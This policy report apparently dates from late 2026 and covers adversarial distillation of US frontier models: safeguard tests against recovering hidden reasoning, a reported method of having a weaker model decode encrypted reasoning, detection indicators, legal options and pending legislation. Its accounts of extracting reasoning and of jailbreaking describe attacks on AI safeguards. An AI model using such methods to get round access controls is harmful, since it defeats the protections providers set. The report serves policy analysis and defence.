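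OpenAI tested the changes using six models as attackers, which adapted to its defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker needs about two tries per success at 54% and 500 at 0.2%, so charging for blocked attempts matters much more in the second case. The results are OpenAI's own and cover only the methods that the six attacking models came up with.

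Another of OpenAI's experiments casts some doubt on how much the hidden reasoning is worth. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that customers normally see. The copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after the initial fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the copy trained on summaries did better. This agrees with the Oxford researchers' finding that a student can recover much of the benefit of full traces from summaries.

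Google's measures are harder to describe because the best evidence is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* recounts an August paper by independent researchers who tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, so Google seems to have blocked at least this method.

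### Advice from the US government

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends that American developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; alter their responses to suspected distillers; and share intelligence with other companies.

The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports another of their indicators, round-the-clock use without the breaks a person would need. Each of these can have an ordinary cause, such as a developer leaving a coding assistant running overnight. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks, which would make false accounts more expensive to open but also delay honest customers.

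The advisory's guidance on altering responses is more questionable. According to Help Net Security, it suggests that a provider could limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers or move them to a weaker model, without telling them. Secrecy gives the operators of a campaign less warning that they need new accounts. But an honest customer penalized by mistake may rely on the worse answers and would not know to complain, as they could after a ban or a visible refusal. The advisory also says that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the customers most likely to be deceived may be the honest ones, who have no such tests.

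The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others sell distillation tools to businesses. A provider can exempt customers who use its own tool, but their requests may look much like an imitator's, so the content of requests is a poor basis for a secret penalty.

### Sharing between companies

A campaign that splits its requests among several providers may look small to each of them. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies do this deliberately, and their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Providers can identify related accounts by comparing network addresses, payment details and prompts with one another. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes such cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum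 and to government channels. It also shares technical indicators with other providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Shared indicators help most when they identify something an operator can't easily replace, such as a payment arrangement or a network of resellers, rather than a prompt, which is easy to reword. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a reseller's address and three others block it, the reseller's honest customers lose access to four services, and each company may take the others' decisions as confirmation of its own.

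### What the controls miss

Almost none of these controls detect or prevent the sale of transcripts, because the conversations look ordinary when they take place and the provider does not see the later sale. The provider can still look for the reseller, whose accounts may share machinery of the kind Khilar describes. But shutting down a reseller stops only future conversations, and it means acting against customers who may not know that anyone is selling their work.

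Protection also varies between services. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company or an aggregator, which may hold the account and payment details the developer would need to link one request to another. Tom's Hardware reported in the autumn that OpenAI was still working to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products. An imitator can look for the least protected route to the same model, or switch to another provider's model or to an open-weight model, which has no access controls.

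None of these measures can recover answers that an imitator has already saved. After a ban, the imitator can still train more student models on those answers, but cannot collect fresh samples to reduce overfitting or ask new questions about whatever a student still gets wrong.

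## Contracts, law and government action

A provider can sue over answers that an imitator has already saved, though it cannot delete them. Distillation itself is not illegal (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026), so the provider would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The developers making the accusations are American, and the debate mainly concerns American law.

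### Breach of contract

OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission, according to Khaleej Times. To recover money for a breach, a provider generally has to prove that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

A provider will find it hard to prove that an imitator agreed to its terms if the imitator worked through other people. If a reseller opened the accounts under false names, the lab that sent requests through those accounts can say that it never accepted any terms. A lab that bought transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may not have used the service for those conversations. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so the provider might have a good claim against the reseller but none against the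 company that trained the student model. A provider that wins may still struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the United States.

### Copyright and trade secrets

A provider has a copyright claim only if it owns the rights to something that the distiller copied. Sokhansanj, in a commentary that the Institute for Law and AI published in July 2026, concludes that it does not. Copyright can protect a model's source code, but a distiller never sees the code and copies only the model's outputs, which are protected only if a person contributed enough to them. Patents don't help either, because training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method, and the leading labs have not claimed that it does.

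A trade secret claim requires information that the owner took reasonable steps to keep secret and that the defendant obtained improperly. A model's ordinary answers are not secret, since anyone with an account can get them. The provider could reply that someone with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn things about the model that no single customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*. It allowed a claim against a competitor accused of scraping enough public life insurance quotes to acquire a valuable part of the database behind them. Sokhansanj thinks this case marks the outer limit of the argument, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. There is also a good technical reason to treat distillation differently. The scraper obtained the plaintiff's own records, while a student model usually has different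 parameters from its teacher and answers many questions differently.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret, and Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would be different if distillers obtained it. If Anthropic and OpenAI can prove their claims that distillers did obtain it, the companies can point to a secret, the encryption that protected it, and the trick used to get around that encryption. A defendant might answer that a company whose model reveals a secret on request has not guarded it well. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed that jailbreaking (using prompts that get around a model's restrictions) was misappropriation of trade secrets, but the parties settled before a ruling.

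### Unauthorised access and fraud

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who enter a computer system without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that whether someone exceeds their access depends on which areas of the system they may enter, not on their purpose. A customer who breaks the terms of service by using a valid account to collect training data for a rival model therefore probably does not break this law.

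Regaining access after a ban is more serious. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Anthropic alleges that distillers used some customers' credentials this way, and that Alibaba moved its traffic to new accounts after a ban. Sokhansanj considers this kind of evasion the most promising basis for legal action. Paying for access with a stolen card is fraud regardless of how the buyer uses the answers.

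Connecting the conduct to the lab is again difficult, because a reseller may have carried out all the deception. A prosecutor would have to show that the lab took part in it or knew about it. A criminal case also needs a defendant whom American authorities can bring to court.

### Evidence of collection, training and harm

Account records are evidence of collection, and statistical tests on a student are evidence of training, but neither measures how much the provider lost.

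A claim of unauthorised access depends mostly on evidence of collection, since breaking into a system is an offence even if the intruder never uses what they took. A contract claim over training a competing model also needs evidence of training. Damages for lost business need evidence of harm, which is the hardest to get. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, an imitator who bought 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would have paid the provider $500,000. To claim more, the provider would have to show that customers left because of abilities the student model had learned from those answers. Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3 to changes in its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and a provider could not disprove this from its own records. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*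 (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work.

### The dispute over "theft"

Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" on practical as well as legal grounds. If the government treats distillation as trade secret theft in cases against foreign labs, the same definition could spread to private lawsuits. Providers would then have something close to a property right in their models' outputs, a right Congress never debated. Sokhansanj would rather the government pursue the use of false accounts and other ways around access controls, and first find out how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities.

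One reason for doubt in the commentary is that Anthropic's February figures showed far fewer exchanges for DeepSeek than for Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models were among China's best. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was much higher, which weakens this example, but that count covers part of July 2026, too late to explain the models DeepSeek had already released.

The case against the labs that copy models can rest on competition and security, whether or not the copying counts as theft. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April that distillers were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as Asia Times reports. He accepted that the resulting models do not match the originals but, according to ASIS International, objected that they can appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks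 at a fraction of the cost. A company that paid for the original research then has to compete on price with one that did not. Just Security adds that the labs gain a lot from these campaigns and risk little, so private defences alone will not stop them. It also warns that the copied abilities may reach China's armed forces, but it infers this from Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users and does not document a case.

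American developers have also drawn on other people's work. Sokhansanj mentions published research, open-source software and users' own conversations, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds pirated books and scraped articles. Tom's Hardware also cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so this is different from using false accounts. American developers' use of other people's work mainly undermines the idea that a provider should own whatever its model writes. It is a poor answer to an accusation of using stolen credentials, because a company that copied books without permission can still be a victim of fraud.

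Both sides say they want to protect permitted distillation. Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios calling it a "vital part" of creating open models, and argues that it helps keep the few companies with the most computing power and user data from controlling AI. Small companies and university groups can use it to make models they can afford to run. But the teacher's owner decides what to permit, and terms such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrict the use most likely to produce a competitor.

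### The White House memorandum

Kratsios made his accusation in NSTM-4, a memorandum to government departments dated 23 April 2026. According to Just Security, the administration promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum imposed no sanctions. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for a policy linking distillation to access to advanced chips.

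Helping developers coordinate may require a change in antitrust policy. Competitors that exchange information can break antitrust law, and their lawyers tend to be cautious. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose members wrote the Just Security article, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. The two agencies gave a similar assurance about cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law the following year. Sokhansanj also supports this approach.

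### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April, would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, under any one of three conditions:

- the querying gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
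- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model.

Investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing, coordination and focus, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Training that the owner's terms allow would not count as an attack. The bill's opening gives model weights and architectures as examples of what these attacks acquire, although ordinary distillation obtains neither.

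The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish the attackers' names for up to five years. Officials would then vote on adding organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations whose access to American technology is restricted. The president could also freeze their American assets, but would not have to. Just Security prefers this discretion to automatic sanctions, because the president could offer to withhold them if a lab stopped its attacks.

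The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a related bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act.

By early December, neither bill had become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating provisions from the BLADE Act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. Two days later, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to it, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). The BLADE Act was not among them. Any bill that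 fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Sanctions and China's response

The administration can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that such listings and other sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any of the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.

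A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner than the chip limits, because the labs use other models' outputs in the later stages of training. He expected the chip limits to have a major effect on the initial training of the labs' flagship models.

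China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI. In private, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times carried. They made no concrete commitments. According to the same report, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. A manufacturing policy that eight Chinese agencies published in January supports distillation for industrial uses, which gives Beijing its own reason to defend the technique.

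### Who else the proposals would affect

Under the House bill's third condition, breaching the provider's terms is enough to count as an "attack", even if the customer used their real name and paid the full price. The bill applies only to foreigners, but not just those from China or Russia, because anyone abroad who carries out an attack counts as an "entity of concern". A Canadian student who trained a small research model on a commercial model's answers, against the provider's terms, would fit the definition as introduced, while an American who did the same would not. The government may never look for such a student, but it would have to publish the name of anyone its assessment identified.

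In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Companies write their own terms and change them often, so a definition based on those terms would let a company change what the government may punish. Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

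The public list also raises a problem of evidence. The government would probably rely on the companies' reports, and the bill bars it from publishing their confidential information on the list without permission, so a wrongly accused organisation might be unable to see the records against it. Maldonado proposes that every listing include a public summary of the evidence.

Sanctions would also affect American businesses that have never distilled anything. According to a Just Security article, Entity List designations would oblige cloud companies and model platforms to screen customers for links to the listed labs. Freezing a lab's assets could disrupt payments and hosting, and it would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on that lab's open-weight models. The article recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.
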